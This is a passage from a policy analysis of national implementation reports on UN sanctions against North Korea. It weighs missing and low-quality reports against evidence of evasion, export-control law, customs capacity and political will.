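If all three are true, missing reports mark the places where evasion is easiest and also help to hide it.

A missing report is harmful in itself only under the premise about monitors. Under the other two, it is a symptom of weak implementation. A government with no sanctions law and no cargo inspections would be just as useful to a smuggler after submitting a two-page report to the UN.

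### Laws without reports, and reports without enforcement

The panel's investigations can be used to check what governments report about themselves. *56 countries involved in violating UNSC Resolutions on North Korea* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019), written for the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research organisation that studies nuclear proliferation, lists every country with a part in a proven or alleged violation, based on the panel's annual report for February 2018 to February 2019. The list is broad enough to include states that only failed to stop a private company, and Georgia, where a trader may not have known that a consignment of vodka was probably going to North Korea.

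Comparing the list with the reporting record turns up every combination of reporting and implementation:

| Country | Reports by October 2022 | Law or enforcement | Alleged violations, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | All eight resolutions | Court fined a manufacturer in 2018 | Aircraft parts sent through a Chinese joint venture |
| China | All eight resolutions | Detailed measures, by its own account | Finance, supply, imports and shipping |
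| Namibia | One report, on six resolutions | Act of 2014 | Military equipment; public works contracts |
| Zambia | None | Act of 2018 | Joint venture; failure to act against listed people or their agents |
| Bangladesh | None | Stopped a violation | None |
| Libya | None | No prosecution or seizure in the period | Military equipment; North Korean banking; business with a listed body |

China has sent ten reports, many detailed, covering all eight resolutions. Yet Albright and colleagues placed China in every category of violation except military cooperation. The panel was investigating how North Korea had obtained pressure transducers for its gas centrifuges from a Chinese company through front companies in Hong Kong. The panel also found 15 Chinese boats fishing under North Korean licences, and a ship that broadcast a false identity to call at Chinese ports.

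China borders North Korea and has more than half of Asia's largest ports, so even a diligent Chinese government would probably face more cases than most governments. A long list of cases therefore doesn't by itself prove that China enforces the sanctions badly. The government's response to those cases is better evidence. A year later, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alleged Sanctions Violations of UNSC Resolutions on North Korea for 2019/2020* did not list China among the states that had acted to remedy alleged violations.

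New Zealand has also reported on all eight resolutions, and it too is among the 56, because spare aircraft parts from a New Zealand manufacturer reached North Korea indirectly. A New Zealand court fined the manufacturer in May 2018, but a table of reports does not show this difference between the two countries.

Zambia has never filed a report, but in 2018 it passed an Anti-terrorism and Non-proliferation Act. Atwood and colleagues think the act covers some of the measures in the committee's template, and they use the case to warn against treating a missing report as a sign of inaction. The warning is fair, but Zambia is a weak example. Albright and colleagues list it for hosting a North Korean joint venture, and in connection with a failure to expel or keep out sanctioned people or those working for them. Some of this may predate the act. But passing the act is only implementation, and nothing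 in either study suggests that Zambia had used it.

Bangladesh is a better counterexample. It has never reported either, but Albright and colleagues name it as one of five states that moved quickly to stop a violation, along with Germany, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Russia. A monitor with only the committee's list of reports would have grouped Bangladesh with Libya.

Namibia passed its Prevention and Combating of Terrorism and Proliferation Activities Act in 2014 but did not submit its first report, which cites the act, until 2017. Until then, anyone judging by missing reports would have thought Namibia had done nothing. The report then made Namibia's record look much better, which was also misleading. Albright and colleagues list Namibia among eleven governments or factions that allegedly colluded with North Korea over military equipment, and among seven that gave public contracts to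 North Korean joint ventures. They included old cases that the panel had not yet resolved, so the dealings may have ended before Namibia reported, but at least some of them probably took place after the 2014 act was passed.

Libya best fits the usual argument. It has filed no reports, and Albright and colleagues list it for military equipment, for failing to expel North Korean bankers or close their offices, and for doing business with a sanctioned body.

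Governments that don't report are probably somewhat less likely to enforce the sanctions, if only because a government too weak to write a report is often too weak to inspect cargo. But there are exceptions among both reporting and non-reporting governments, and one of them is the country with the most evasion.

### Where evaders do business

RAND, a US research institute, has used the panel's reports to map where North Korea evades sanctions. Atwood and colleagues give two versions of a figure from RAND's *North Korean Sanctions Evasion Techniques*, which King Mallory wrote in 2021. In one passage, they write that 65% of more than 540 entities involved in evasion were active in 31 Asian countries. In another, they write that the panel found such entities in 31 of Asia's 48 countries, "65 per cent". The second version is almost certainly correct, since 31 is 65% of 48. The matching figure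 for Africa is also a share of countries, with 150 entities in 38 of 54 countries, or 70%.

The 65% is a share of countries, so it means that the panel found evasion in a slightly smaller part of Asia than of Africa. It would put about two-thirds of the evasion in those Asian countries only if it were a share of entities. Asia still had far more evasion in total, with about 17 entities per affected country compared with four in Africa, although China raises the Asian average.

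*North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UN detected evasion in close to 140 countries between 2010 and 2022. China and Russia together accounted for just over half of it, although both have reported on all eight resolutions. Asia had the most detected evasion, followed by Africa and then Europe, where every state has filed at least one report.

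This shows that a monitor who used missing reports to decide where to look for evasion would have started in the wrong places. Evaders may still work through states that don't implement the sanctions, since many governments would say that China and Russia don't.

A more direct test uses the Peddling Peril Index, in which the Institute scores 200 countries, territories and other entities on their controls over trade in goods useful for weapons. The maximum is 1,300 points and the overall average was 489. Albright and colleagues give average scores for the countries in each category of alleged violation:

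| Alleged violation | Countries and territories | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Military cooperation | 15 | 326 |
| Business and finance | 28 | 446 |
| Shipping | 14 | 477 |
| Imports from North Korea | 13 | 494 |
| Supplying goods to North Korea | 16 | 573 |
| **All categories** | **56** | **454** |

(The shipping figure combines two averages that they give separately. Many countries appear in more than one row.)

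Albright and colleagues stress that over two-thirds of the 56 countries had "grossly insufficient" trade controls. This is less striking than it sounds, because weak controls are common everywhere and would be common on almost any long list of countries. The 56 score only 35 points below the overall average.

The premise holds for military cooperation, where the governments themselves were often the customers, but not for supply. The countries through which North Korea obtained goods have better controls than average. So do the five places with most of the business and finance cases (China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates), whose average score is 602. Albright and colleagues rate the export-control law of all five as adequate.

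The likely reason is that a buyer needs a place that has the goods and banks that other banks will deal with. Testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, describes North Korean firms in Southeast Asia that appear on paper under Singaporean, Malaysian or Vietnamese names. Their local partners open accounts at fairly reputable banks, which often don't know whom they are serving. Established contacts also matter. War on the Rocks' *Walls and Ladders*, an analysis of the panel's report on 2017, credits North Korea's "resilient business relationships around the world" with helping it keep pace with four new resolutions in one year.

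The list of 56 can also be roughly compared with which states filed reports. It includes 53 UN members (counting Bolivia, which appears only in the details), plus the British Virgin Islands, Hong Kong and Taiwan. At least 30 of the 53 had filed a report on North Korea by October 2022. Atwood and colleagues and the GAO audit together identify 27 of these. Another nine of the 53 are in Asia, where only seven states never reported. One of those seven, Bangladesh, isn't on the list, so at least three of the nine must have filed. Libya, Seychelles and Zambia had certainly filed nothing.

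The list therefore contains between three and 23 non-reporting states. If reporting had no connection with violations, one would expect about 17, since 62 of 192 states are non-reporting. So these figures don't show whether non-reporting states are more likely than others to be on the list. But even if the true number is 23, the panel's report for that year did not link the other 39 non-reporting states, nearly two-thirds of the 62, to any violation.

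### Weighing the gap by trade and by route

The gap in reporting looks less dangerous if one weights states by trade, because it then almost disappears. The nine countries with about two-thirds of the world's port traffic had answered 69 of 72 requests for reports, or 96%, compared with about half for all states.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because five of the nine (China, Malaysia, Singapore, the Emirates and Vietnam) are among the 56. Atwood and colleagues also rank ports by containers, which makes the biggest ports an imperfect guide to North Korea's illicit trade. Much of that trade is in oil and coal, which usually travel in tankers and bulk carriers and sometimes change ships at sea.

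The gap in controls looks large when measured by the routes open to a trader. Suppose a trader could send a shipment through any of ten countries with equal amounts of trade, and nine of them would stop it. Controls would cover 90% of the trade, but they would not stop this trader, because he would use the tenth country.

Real evaders have less freedom than that. In 2018 and 2019 the panel investigated a tanker that had sailed as the *Yuk Tung*. According to Albright and colleagues, the people behind it renamed and reflagged the ship repeatedly, stole another vessel's identity and sent false tracking signals. On paper the oil was going to a buyer in the Emirates, but it probably went to North Korea. The network had companies or agents in the British Virgin Islands, Seychelles, the Emirates, Singapore and Taiwan.

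Seychelles is the only UN member among them that never filed a report. Singapore and the United Kingdom, which is responsible for the British Virgin Islands, have reported on all eight resolutions. The network may well have benefited from a state that had never reported, but it also needed Singapore, where a broker arranged the oil.

The two ways of weighing fit different parts of such a scheme. A smuggler can register a company or a ship almost anywhere, so the weakest state matters most there. *From Pyongyang to Primorsk* (Vassalotti, 2026) describes the same method on a larger scale in Russia's "shadow fleet" of tankers, which move between registries, ports and shell companies. A refinery, a deep-water port or a well-connected bank is much harder to replace, so the quality of enforcement in a few large trading states matters most for those.

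Even when an activity can move between countries, a state with weak controls may still file reports. Albright and colleagues name six countries whose flags flew on ships that made transfers at sea with North Korean vessels: Belize, Comoros, Equatorial Guinea, Russia, Sierra Leone and Togo. Russia and Togo had reported on every resolution, and Equatorial Guinea had filed at least four reports, so missing reports alone don't explain the shipowners' choice of flags.

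### What monitors can see without reports

The panel found violations in Libya, Seychelles and Zambia, although none of these countries had told the committee anything about its own laws. *How Countries Continue to Underestimate Their Risk Exposure to North Korea*, from the London defence institute RUSI, gives an idea of how much the panel learned in total. RUSI turned the panel's reports into a database of nearly 6,000 people, companies, ships and events in 139 countries.

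Much of the evidence on trade came from customs statistics. Albright and colleagues note that the panel relied heavily on the Global Trade Atlas, a database of such figures, for cases involving metals, machinery and vehicles. NK News' *KP or KR?* found that several countries had declared banned trade with North Korea in public data, but suggested that some had entered the code for the wrong Korea. A few of the 56 may therefore be included because of such errors.

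Customs data can also omit the trade that matters most. NCNK's *China-DPRK Trade*, from a US organisation that promotes engagement with North Korea, notes that Beijing has at times left important goods, especially oil exports, out of its trade figures. China had reported on every resolution, but at times it withheld figures that monitors needed more than another account of its laws.

By the end, the UN Panel of Experts itself gave national implementation reports little space. The main text of its September 2021 report covered them in less than a page, compared with about two pages for the section on the unintended effects of sanctions (UN Panel of Experts, 2021).

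Still, the worry about monitors has some force, because counts of violations measure detection as well as evasion. When the number of countries on its list rose from 49 to 52, the Institute for Science and International Security (2018) took this as a sign of stronger enforcement and better reporting of violations. By the same reasoning, a country may have few recorded violations only because nobody looked for them. North Korean firms may be working undisturbed in some of the non-reporting states with no alleged violations, and neither RAND's figures nor the list of 56 can rule that out.

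More implementation reports probably would not fix this, though. An investigator looking into a suspicious company registration needs the local authorities to answer a letter and hand over the company's records. A state can do that, or refuse, whether or not it has filed its implementation reports. Atwood and colleagues accept that cooperation with the panel supports enforcement in its own right, but they did not measure it. Albright and colleagues suggest pressing hardest on the states complicit in violations, particularly those that refuse to act or do not answer the panel's enquiries. They do not mention missing implementation reports in that recommendation.

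### The quality of the reports

The panel complained about the reports states filed as well as the missing ones. In 2019 it wrote that both the quantity and the quality of reporting needed to improve "across the board". It described the 37 mid-term reports it had received as uneven and noted that their content varied considerably by region.

Atwood and colleagues found several recurring weaknesses in the way governments describe their laws:

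- some cite laws without explaining how they help to apply the resolution;
- some list disarmament treaties they have joined, in place of national law;
- some describe measures but give no legal basis for them;
- some claim that national acts ensure full compliance, without linking them to any particular resolution.

A government may also report that it has set up a special body to oversee the sanctions, but say little about the body's powers or work. Many governments describe passing the resolutions on to ministries, regional governments and private institutions. This seldom went beyond sharing information, though in some cases it led to a permanent structure. Stock phrases recur across reports, perhaps because some drafters worked from another country's text, or perhaps only because diplomats tend to write alike. Either way, the reader learns little from these phrases about the particular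 state.

There has been some improvement. After resolution 2270 extended the embargo to small arms in 2016, more governments gave details of their arms controls.

Most reports also go out of date. Atwood and colleagues found that states seldom followed up after reporting on a resolution. By October 2022 Namibia's only report was five years old, and the committee had no later one showing whether the authorities had ever used the 2014 act.

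A complete reporting record can be weak evidence of implementation, as Eritrea shows. Its first and only report, sent in 2018, covered all eight resolutions. Later that year the Security Council lifted an arms embargo on Eritrea itself, which the government may have had in mind when it reported. A count by resolution now ranks Eritrea alongside Japan, but Albright and colleagues list it among the states that allegedly colluded with North Korea over military equipment.

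### What a report is evidence of

A document is good evidence for a claim when it would be much less likely to exist if the claim were false. By that standard, a general implementation report is weak evidence of enforcement, because a foreign ministry with enough staff can write one whether the country's customs service searches every suspect container or none. The report does show that somebody in the government is responsible for answering the UN.

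More specific reports are stronger evidence of implementation. Any government can easily write that all competent authorities have taken the necessary measures, but one that gives the date of a seizure and the name of the ship takes a risk if it made them up.

| What the committee has | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No report | The government has little capacity or interest, or refuses to take part | Whether it has laws, and whether it has stopped a shipment |
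| General assurances | Officials know about the resolution | Almost everything else |
| Named laws and agencies | A legal basis that outsiders can look up | Whether anyone uses it |
| Dated cases or figures | Enforcement in those cases | How many others the authorities missed or ignored |

A missing report is weaker evidence of poor implementation than a missing law, which an outsider can often check for in the national statute book. A missing report is a reason to ask the government questions, more urgently if the state also has a large port, a ship registry or a history of dealings with North Korea. But it shouldn't count as a violation of the trade bans, and a list of non-reporting states is a poor guide to where evasion happens. Atwood and colleagues concede that the reporting record is of limited use for measuring compliance.

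Even in a detailed report, the government chooses what to include, and no template can change that. China could describe its own measures accurately in all ten of its reports and still leave out the cases the panel was asking about.

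## Missing export-control law and customs capacity

Some governments leave export controls out of their reports because they have none to describe. GAO listed a lack of technical capacity among the reasons member states had not reported by 2015. But the figures suggest that a lack of export-control laws better explains why some reports have little detail than why others were never submitted.

### What a state needs before it can report truthfully

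The *Best Practice Guide on UN Security Council Resolution (UNSCR) 1540* from the OSCE, Europe's main regional security organisation, accepts that there is no single model for export controls. But it lists elements that any effective system needs, including a clear legal basis for jurisdiction over the people and firms involved.

| What the state needs | What it can still write without it | What it cannot truthfully write |
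|---|---|---|
| A law that gives UN decisions domestic force | That it sent the resolution to its ministries | That a trader who breaks the ban commits an offence |
| A control list | That it opposes the spread of weapons | Which sensors or machine tools need a licence |
| A licensing office | That the law requires a licence | Who decides, and how many applications they refused |
| Powers over transit, transshipment, re-export and brokering | That its own factories may not sell to North Korea | That it can stop foreign goods in its port, or a deal that a resident arranges abroad |
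| Customs officers who can recognise listed goods | That officers may open containers | That they would probably notice a banned item |
| Penalties | That the law forbids the trade | What happens to people who carry on with it |
| An office that gathers the answers | What the foreign ministry itself knows | What customs seized, or which accounts the banks froze |

Some sanctions don't need all seven. A customs service can keep out North Korean coal or seafood with little more than a legal order and a tariff code.

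Dual-use goods are much harder to regulate. A pressure transducer is an ordinary industrial sensor, and only some models are good enough for a gas centrifuge, so the control list has to set technical thresholds. Many governments copy their lists from groups of supplier states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for instance, has one list for specifically nuclear goods and another for dual-use goods. Because no list can cover everything, stronger laws add a catch-all clause, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if they may be going to a weapons programme.

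The fourth row of the table combines four separate powers, and a state can have some without the others:

- **Transit:** goods cross the country on their way elsewhere, often without leaving the ship or lorry.
- **Transshipment:** a carrier moves the goods from one ship or aircraft to another.
- **Re-export:** a firm imports the goods and later sends them abroad.
- **Brokering:** somebody in the country arranges a sale between two others, and the goods may never enter it.

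*The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) describes how buyers for Iran and North Korea exploit gaps in these powers. They often declare a false end user, transship the goods and route the payment through countries with weak controls. A state whose law covers only its own manufacturers can report on them accurately and still be useful to such buyers. An AI compute regime would need the same four powers over chips.

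### How many states lack the law

All states must already control these exports, whatever they think of the sanctions on Iran or North Korea. Resolution 1540 (2004) requires them to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and to maintain effective export controls for that purpose. Its committee keeps a matrix for each state showing which measures the state has in place. *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), by the Chaudfontaine Group, a think tank of academics, companies and officials, calls the matrices a useful reference for identifying the main elements of a trade-control system.

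The 1540 Committee periodically reviews progress. Its 2016 review, quoted in the Stimson Center's *Integrated Implementation of Strategic Trade Control Regimes* (2022), found that export controls had improved somewhat but that many states still had a lot to do. The Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) describes the result of the latest review, from 2022, only in general terms, saying that states had made significant progress but that full implementation remained a long-term task. The next review is due in 2027, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office.

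Albright and colleagues looked for the export-control laws of all 200 countries and territories in the Peddling Peril Index, translated many of the texts themselves, and counted how many countries and territories fell into each of five groups.

| Export-control law | Number | What it typically covers |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 76 | Nuclear goods, dual-use goods and conventional weapons |
| Somewhat comprehensive | 6 | Nuclear goods and conventional weapons |
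| Deficient | 28 | Transfers of nuclear material, under nuclear safety and security law |
| Seriously deficient | 35 | Conventional weapons only |
| Non-existent or severely deficient | 55 | Small arms, or radioactive material under environmental law, if anything |

Only 38% have a comprehensive law, and 45% are in the two lowest groups. Albright and colleagues complain that some governments cite environmental laws to the 1540 Committee as if they were export controls on weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to tell whether these governments misunderstood the question or had no more relevant laws to cite.

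The boundaries between the groups are not exact. Albright and colleagues describe Morocco in their text as a new member of the comprehensive group, but list it one group lower in their table of countries. UNODA reported in 2026 that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, had enacted export-control laws. Albright and colleagues had put four of the eleven in the top group and three in the next, so the count depends on how much a law must cover.

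The list of countries also helps explain some of the implementation reports. Qatar, whose 2024 report did not explain how the country controls exports, is in the "deficient" group. Zambia is in the lowest group despite its 2018 act against terrorism and proliferation, which suggests that the act does not function as an export-control law.

### Reporting without an export-control law

Seven of the 200 entries, including Hong Kong and Taiwan, are not UN members. The other 193 can be sorted into the same regions as the reports on North Korea.

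| Region | States | Comprehensive export-control law, 2023 | Ever reported on North Korea, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 2 | 24 |
| Americas | 35 | 6 | 20 |
| Asia | 46 | 20 | 39 |
| Europe | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Oceania | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **192** | **73** | **130** |

Comprehensive export-control laws and national reports coincide perfectly in Europe but not elsewhere. In Africa, only Kenya and South Africa have such a law, yet 24 states have reported. Worldwide, at least 57 of the 130 reporting states did so without one, even assuming that every state with such a law reported.

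Colombia, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador and Guatemala have reported on all eight North Korea resolutions despite having no comprehensive export-control law. They can describe travel bans, bank rules and import bans, but they can't truthfully describe a working licensing system for dual-use goods.

The non-reporting states seem to have weaker laws. Atwood and colleagues name some of the 62, and others can be identified from their figures by elimination. None of these 23 states has a comprehensive law. Bangladesh, Cameroon and Tuvalu are in the middle group, and the other 20 are in the lowest two. But most of the 23 are small island states, so they aren't a fair sample of the rest of the 62.

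A country may also pass a law some time before it has an office to apply it. Albright and colleagues could not find the necessary licensing process in Thailand, Panama or Kenya, which had all recently passed comprehensive laws. Any of the three could truthfully cite its new law in a report. Chile, Laos and Tunisia had drafted laws but not yet adopted them.

### How the Peddling Peril Index works

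Export-control law is only one part of the index, which is meant to measure whether a state's whole system would stop illicit trade. Albright and colleagues score each country on 104 indicators in five areas.

| Area | Maximum points | Average share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 100 | 58% |
| Legislation | 200 | 63% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | 54% |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 400 | 30% |
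| Enforcement | 400 | 42% |

Most indicators in the first three areas are worth five, ten or 15 raw points, depending on how important Albright and colleagues think they are. They then scale each area's raw total to the maximum in the table. A country can also lose points, gain extra credit, or move up or down in two rounds of expert judgement.

In the 2023/2024 edition the average total was 579 points, 33 more than in the 2021 edition. France came first with 1,083, and the lowest score was minus 188. Only 79 of the 200 earned more than half the available points.

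These totals are a poor guide to which laws a country lacks. A country can earn 130 raw points for legislation, including 15 for a transshipment law. Those 15 convert to about 23 of the 1,300 total points, so a port state without such a law loses less than 2% of the total. It can also earn legislation points for having a criminal investigation agency or for protecting intellectual property.

Albright and colleagues consider 58 countries a transshipment concern. Of these, 25 scored more than half the available points, but 11 of the 25, including Bangladesh, Chile and Saudi Arabia, had no comprehensive export-control law. A monitor who wants to know whether a state could stop a container should check its laws rather than its rank.

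Albright and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- They depend on public information, so they can't see how well an intelligence service detects smuggling networks.
- They did not visit the countries or send them questionnaires, although they interviewed experts who knew the systems of more than 60.
- The indicators concentrate on nuclear trade.
- Small changes between editions make exact comparisons over time difficult, although scores also rose on the 99 indicators that stayed the same.

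The index is also a less independent check on reporting than it first appears. Its data on transit and transshipment come largely from the 1540 matrices of 2020, which include much that governments reported about themselves. An empty cell earns no points, so a state that never told the 1540 Committee about its transit law may look as if it has none, unless Albright and colleagues found the law elsewhere.

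### Customs officers and the goods in front of them

The indicators for customs are less direct than those for law. They include whether a country can track consignments, selects shipments for inspection according to risk, and processes export declarations electronically. These systems help officers find the right container to open, but they don't show whether the officers could tell a controlled transducer from an ordinary one.

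Experts also disagree about what good customs work looks like. The World Bank considers repeated physical inspections of the same shipment a sign of inefficiency. Albright and colleagues award points for them, since each inspection is another chance to find something. Both views are reasonable, but a port that follows the World Bank's advice would lose points on this indicator. Albright and colleagues reduced the indicator's weight because its figures date from 2018 or earlier.

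The evidence is weakest for customs services. Most countries have an automated customs system, often with UN software, but buying software is easier than training people to identify specialised equipment that they may see only once in a career. The average score of 54% for monitoring and detecting trade probably reflects how efficiently countries process ordinary cargo more than how many banned goods they would catch.

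### Income and fragility

Atwood and colleagues tested the link between capacity and reporting in two ways, first using national income per person. The rates and the last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Income group | States | Never reported | Rate | Resolutions covered per reporting state | Documents per reporting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 59 | 7 | 12% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
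| Upper-middle | 52 | 12 | 23% | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Lower-middle | 53 | 26 | 49% | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Low | 27 | 17 | 63% | 5.7 | 1.7 |

(The groups add up to 191 states and 669 documents. The missing state is probably Venezuela, which has sent one report.)

A low-income state is about five times as likely as a high-income state never to have reported. But the low-income states that do report cover about as many resolutions as middle-income states, in far fewer documents. Getting started seems to take a lot of work, such as finding out who is responsible and what the committee wants, and each further resolution much less. Alternatively, the ten low-income states that reported may have been unusually keen.

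The second test used the Fragile States Index, in which the Fund for Peace, a research organisation, scores how vulnerable states are to collapse. Of the 50 least fragile states, 48 (96%) had reported at least once, compared with 22 (45%) of the 49 most fragile.

Both tests have exceptions. Some very fragile states have reported on everything, and seven rich island states have reported on nothing. The overall pattern is still too strong to be chance, but it is hard to say what causes it.

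Much of the high-income group's apparent advantage in reporting may come from EU membership. All 27 EU members have reported, and nearly all of them are high-income. Atwood and colleagues attribute their record partly to the EU's own measures against North Korea, which put the UN sanctions into European law. Of the roughly 33 high-income states outside the EU, seven, or about one in five, never reported, which is almost the same rate as among upper-middle-income states.

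Poor states also tend to have smaller missions in New York, less trade and fewer busy ports. Any of these could reduce reporting, even in a country with excellent officials. A correlation between income and reporting can't separate these factors or show why a particular government hasn't reported.

Atwood and colleagues suggest that fragility may matter more than income. Their figures don't show which matters more, because the two are closely related. The 25 least fragile states are all high-income, and 17 of the 25 most fragile are low-income. Separating their effects would require comparing states with similar incomes but different levels of fragility.

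Another problem is that the fragility scores are from 2022, while the reports go back to 2006. Venezuela sent its only report in 2016, when it was the 63rd most fragile state. By 2022 it ranked 26th, so its 2022 score reflects much worse conditions than when it reported.

### Police training in Uganda

A government may also fail to apply a sanction because its officials don't know about it. North Koreans trained Ugandan police while UN sanctions were in force, and Ugandan officials said they did not know the training was banned.

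Ignorance is a believable excuse here, though a convenient one. The early resolutions banned training connected with arms, and someone arranging a course for police officers might not have thought of it as an arms deal. In March 2016 the Council made explicit in resolution 2270 that the ban covers hosting trainers for the police, so an official who had read it could no longer claim to be unsure.

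Better customs controls would not have helped, because customs inspects goods and instructors enter on visas. The ministry in charge of the police needed someone to tell it what the resolutions prohibited. The office that collects answers for a report is well placed to do this, since it already has to contact each ministry about the sanctions.

Uganda also filed reports on North Korea, at least one by April 2015 and five by October 2022, the most of any low-income country. A foreign ministry can evidently know enough to report while officials elsewhere in the government don't know the rules.

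### The work of writing a report

According to Atwood and colleagues, the panel of experts gave several reasons for late and missing reports in 2010, including a lack of resources, experience and awareness, different national priorities, and slow procedures between agencies. Of these, only national priorities are clearly a matter of choice.

Direct figures for the hours that reporting takes are hard to find. The template asks two questions about each requirement, and there are 21 types of sanction, so even one requirement per type would mean 42 answers. Most of these would have to come from outside the foreign ministry. The Council asked for reports on five resolutions between March 2016 and December 2017.

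Many people may have to contribute to a national report. In April 2026, more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended Costa Rica's two-day workshop on its plan for applying resolution 1540, according to UNODA. An action plan is more ambitious than an implementation report, and the UN helped to organise the workshop. Still, a small foreign ministry that wanted to report fully on North Korea would have to approach many of the same offices.

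The sanctions committees also compete with other bodies for the same officials' time. Atwood and colleagues cite a study of eight reporting systems for conventional arms alone, which found that participation had fallen in many of them and that states often had to send much the same information more than once. Of the 62 states that never reported on North Korea, 34 belong to the Arms Trade Treaty, which has its own reporting requirements. Atwood and colleagues think "reporting fatigue" is a likely cause of the poor response on North Korea.

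Fatigue explains the missing reports better than a complete inability to write them. By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had described their weapons controls to the 1540 Committee at least once. These must include at least 54 of the 62 states that had sent nothing on North Korea by 2022. At least 47 of the 62 have also reported under the UN's programme against the illicit trade in small arms.

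However, a first report doesn't show that a ministry can keep reporting. The small-arms programme calls for a report every two years. Of Africa's 54 states, 53 have sent at least one, but 18 had sent no more than three in about two decades.

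## Low interest, political refusal, and how to tell them from incapacity

A government that is able to write a report may still choose not to. On North Korea it could have any of three motives:

- the sanctions seem irrelevant, because the country has no trade or other ties with North Korea;
- the government values its ties with North Korea and doesn't want to damage or expose them;
- the government rejects the sanctions as illegitimate.

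A government that fails to report because the sanctions seem irrelevant to it has low interest, and might report if someone made it easy enough. A government that withholds a report to protect its ties with the sanctioned country, or because it rejects the sanctions, is refusing for political reasons, and help with the paperwork is unlikely to change that. The committee would need to respond differently in each case, but its list of missing reports doesn't show the reason.

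### Island states with no North Korean trade

Low interest is the most natural explanation for missing reports from the small islands of the Pacific and the Caribbean. Ten of the 14 states in Oceania have never reported on North Korea, and Atwood and colleagues link this partly to their very limited historical relations with the country. Members of the 1718 Committee told GAO in 2015 that some states give the sanctions low priority because they don't think North Korea affects them directly. They added that states far from North Korea, or without diplomatic or trade relations with it, may see no need to apply the sanctions at all.

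Such governments have a reasonable case for not reporting. A small foreign ministry may have only a few officials for all its UN business. If one of them spends a week confirming that the country sells no machine tools to North Korea, more urgent work has to wait, and the committee learns only what it could have guessed.

However, a lack of ties should make the report easy to write. A state can write that it has no contact with North Korea and leave most of the template blank, as several have done. The Marshall Islands has submitted only one report, on resolution 1718, and Vanuatu only one, on resolution 2270. Irrelevance explains why a report has low priority, but a government that has sent nothing in 16 years must also have had little reason to finish even a short one.

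A government can also wrongly believe that the sanctions are irrelevant to it. Seychelles has never submitted a report, but the network behind the tanker *Yuk Tung* had companies or agents there.

### African governments with old military ties

Many African governments have had relations with North Korea since the liberation movements of the 1960s to 1980s. According to Atwood and colleagues, many came to depend on North Korean weapons because they were cheap and available, and North Korea has since used these relationships to earn hard currency for its weapons programmes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea still evading UN sanctions, agency panel says*, the panel of experts found in early 2016 that North Korea was still trading arms and related material with Africa despite the sanctions.

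The sanctions cut off an army with North Korean equipment from its supplier of spare parts and training. To report truthfully, its government would have to admit to dealings that the Council has banned, and a false report could embarrass it if the panel later found the contracts. Sending nothing avoids both problems. Governments may also want to keep arms purchases secret for ordinary military reasons, which Atwood and colleagues mention as a possible influence on arms reporting in general.

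Libya fits this explanation, since it has never reported and has faced allegations of military dealings with North Korea. But such dealings evidently don't stop a government from reporting. Namibia and Eritrea have faced similar allegations and have reported, as has Uganda, whose police had North Korean instructors. Outside Africa, GAO's appendix shows that Cuba had reported on resolutions 1718 and 1874 by April 2015, although it had loaded arms onto the *Chong Chon Gang* in 2013.

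North Korea's seven closest neighbours, including China, its main trading partner, have reported on every resolution. This also counts against ties to the sanctioned state as a general explanation for missing reports, although earlier research that Atwood and colleagues cite found that the neighbours of states under arms embargoes often fail to report or to answer monitors.

RAND's figures help to show how far irrelevance and ties can explain Africa's record. The panel found North Korean-linked entities in 38 of the 54 African countries between 2010 and 2021, which leaves 16 where it found none. Since 30 African states have never reported, at least 14 of the 30 had such an entity on their territory at some point. The sanctions were therefore relevant to these 14 whether or not their governments knew it. At the same time, at least eight of the 38 countries with such entities had reported.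 (An entity can be a small trading company that the government has never heard of, so its presence doesn't prove that the government values its ties with North Korea.)

### Iran and Syria

By April 2015, neither Iran nor Syria had reported on any of the three North Korea resolutions that then asked for reports. GAO does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that both governments rejected the sanctions.

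Iran was itself under four sanctions resolutions at the time and had refused the Council's demand to suspend uranium enrichment. Reporting on how it applied Council sanctions to North Korea would have implied that the Council was entitled to impose measures like those Iran was resisting. A government could also object on principle. The Council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and can veto any sanctions on themselves, so sanctions on other countries' weapons programmes may look like a double standard. On this view, submitting even an empty report would mean accepting the sanctions as legitimate.

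UN members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including those they dislike. This obliges them to enforce the trade bans, but the reports were probably not compulsory in April 2015, so withholding one was an easy way to show disagreement.

Ties to North Korea could explain the two countries' silence equally well. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the panel found in 2016 that North Korea was still exporting ballistic missile items to the Middle East, though the article did not name the buyers. Civil war may also have kept Syria from reporting, but the war began in 2011, when Syria's reports on the first two resolutions were already overdue. A public statement rejecting the sanctions would be much better evidence of a principled objection than a missing report.

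### Why unwillingness can look like incapacity

Carisch and Rickard-Martin, two sanctions researchers whom Atwood and colleagues quote, argue that capacity and political will are so closely related that it is "often difficult to determine" which is lacking. Each can affect the other. A government that doesn't care about the sanctions won't assign anyone to them, and after ten years none of its officials will know how to write the report. A government with too few officials has to prioritize its duties and may never get to a report on North Korea.

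The reasons the panel gave in 2016 for poor implementation included both unwillingness ("lack of political will" and "low prioritization") and incapacity (inadequate national laws and a poor understanding of the resolutions).

The committee on sanctions against Al-Qaida and the Taliban faced the same question in 2004. Its chairman, Heraldo Muñoz of Chile, told the Council that a missing report did not necessarily show a lack of will, according to Scoop's *States Need Help To Report On Al-Qaida, Taliban Sanctions*. Fifteen of the non-reporting states had explained in writing why they couldn't report. Later that year, the committee took a harder line and asked how far states' "continued failure" to report indicated a lack of commitment and political will (UN Security Council, 2004).

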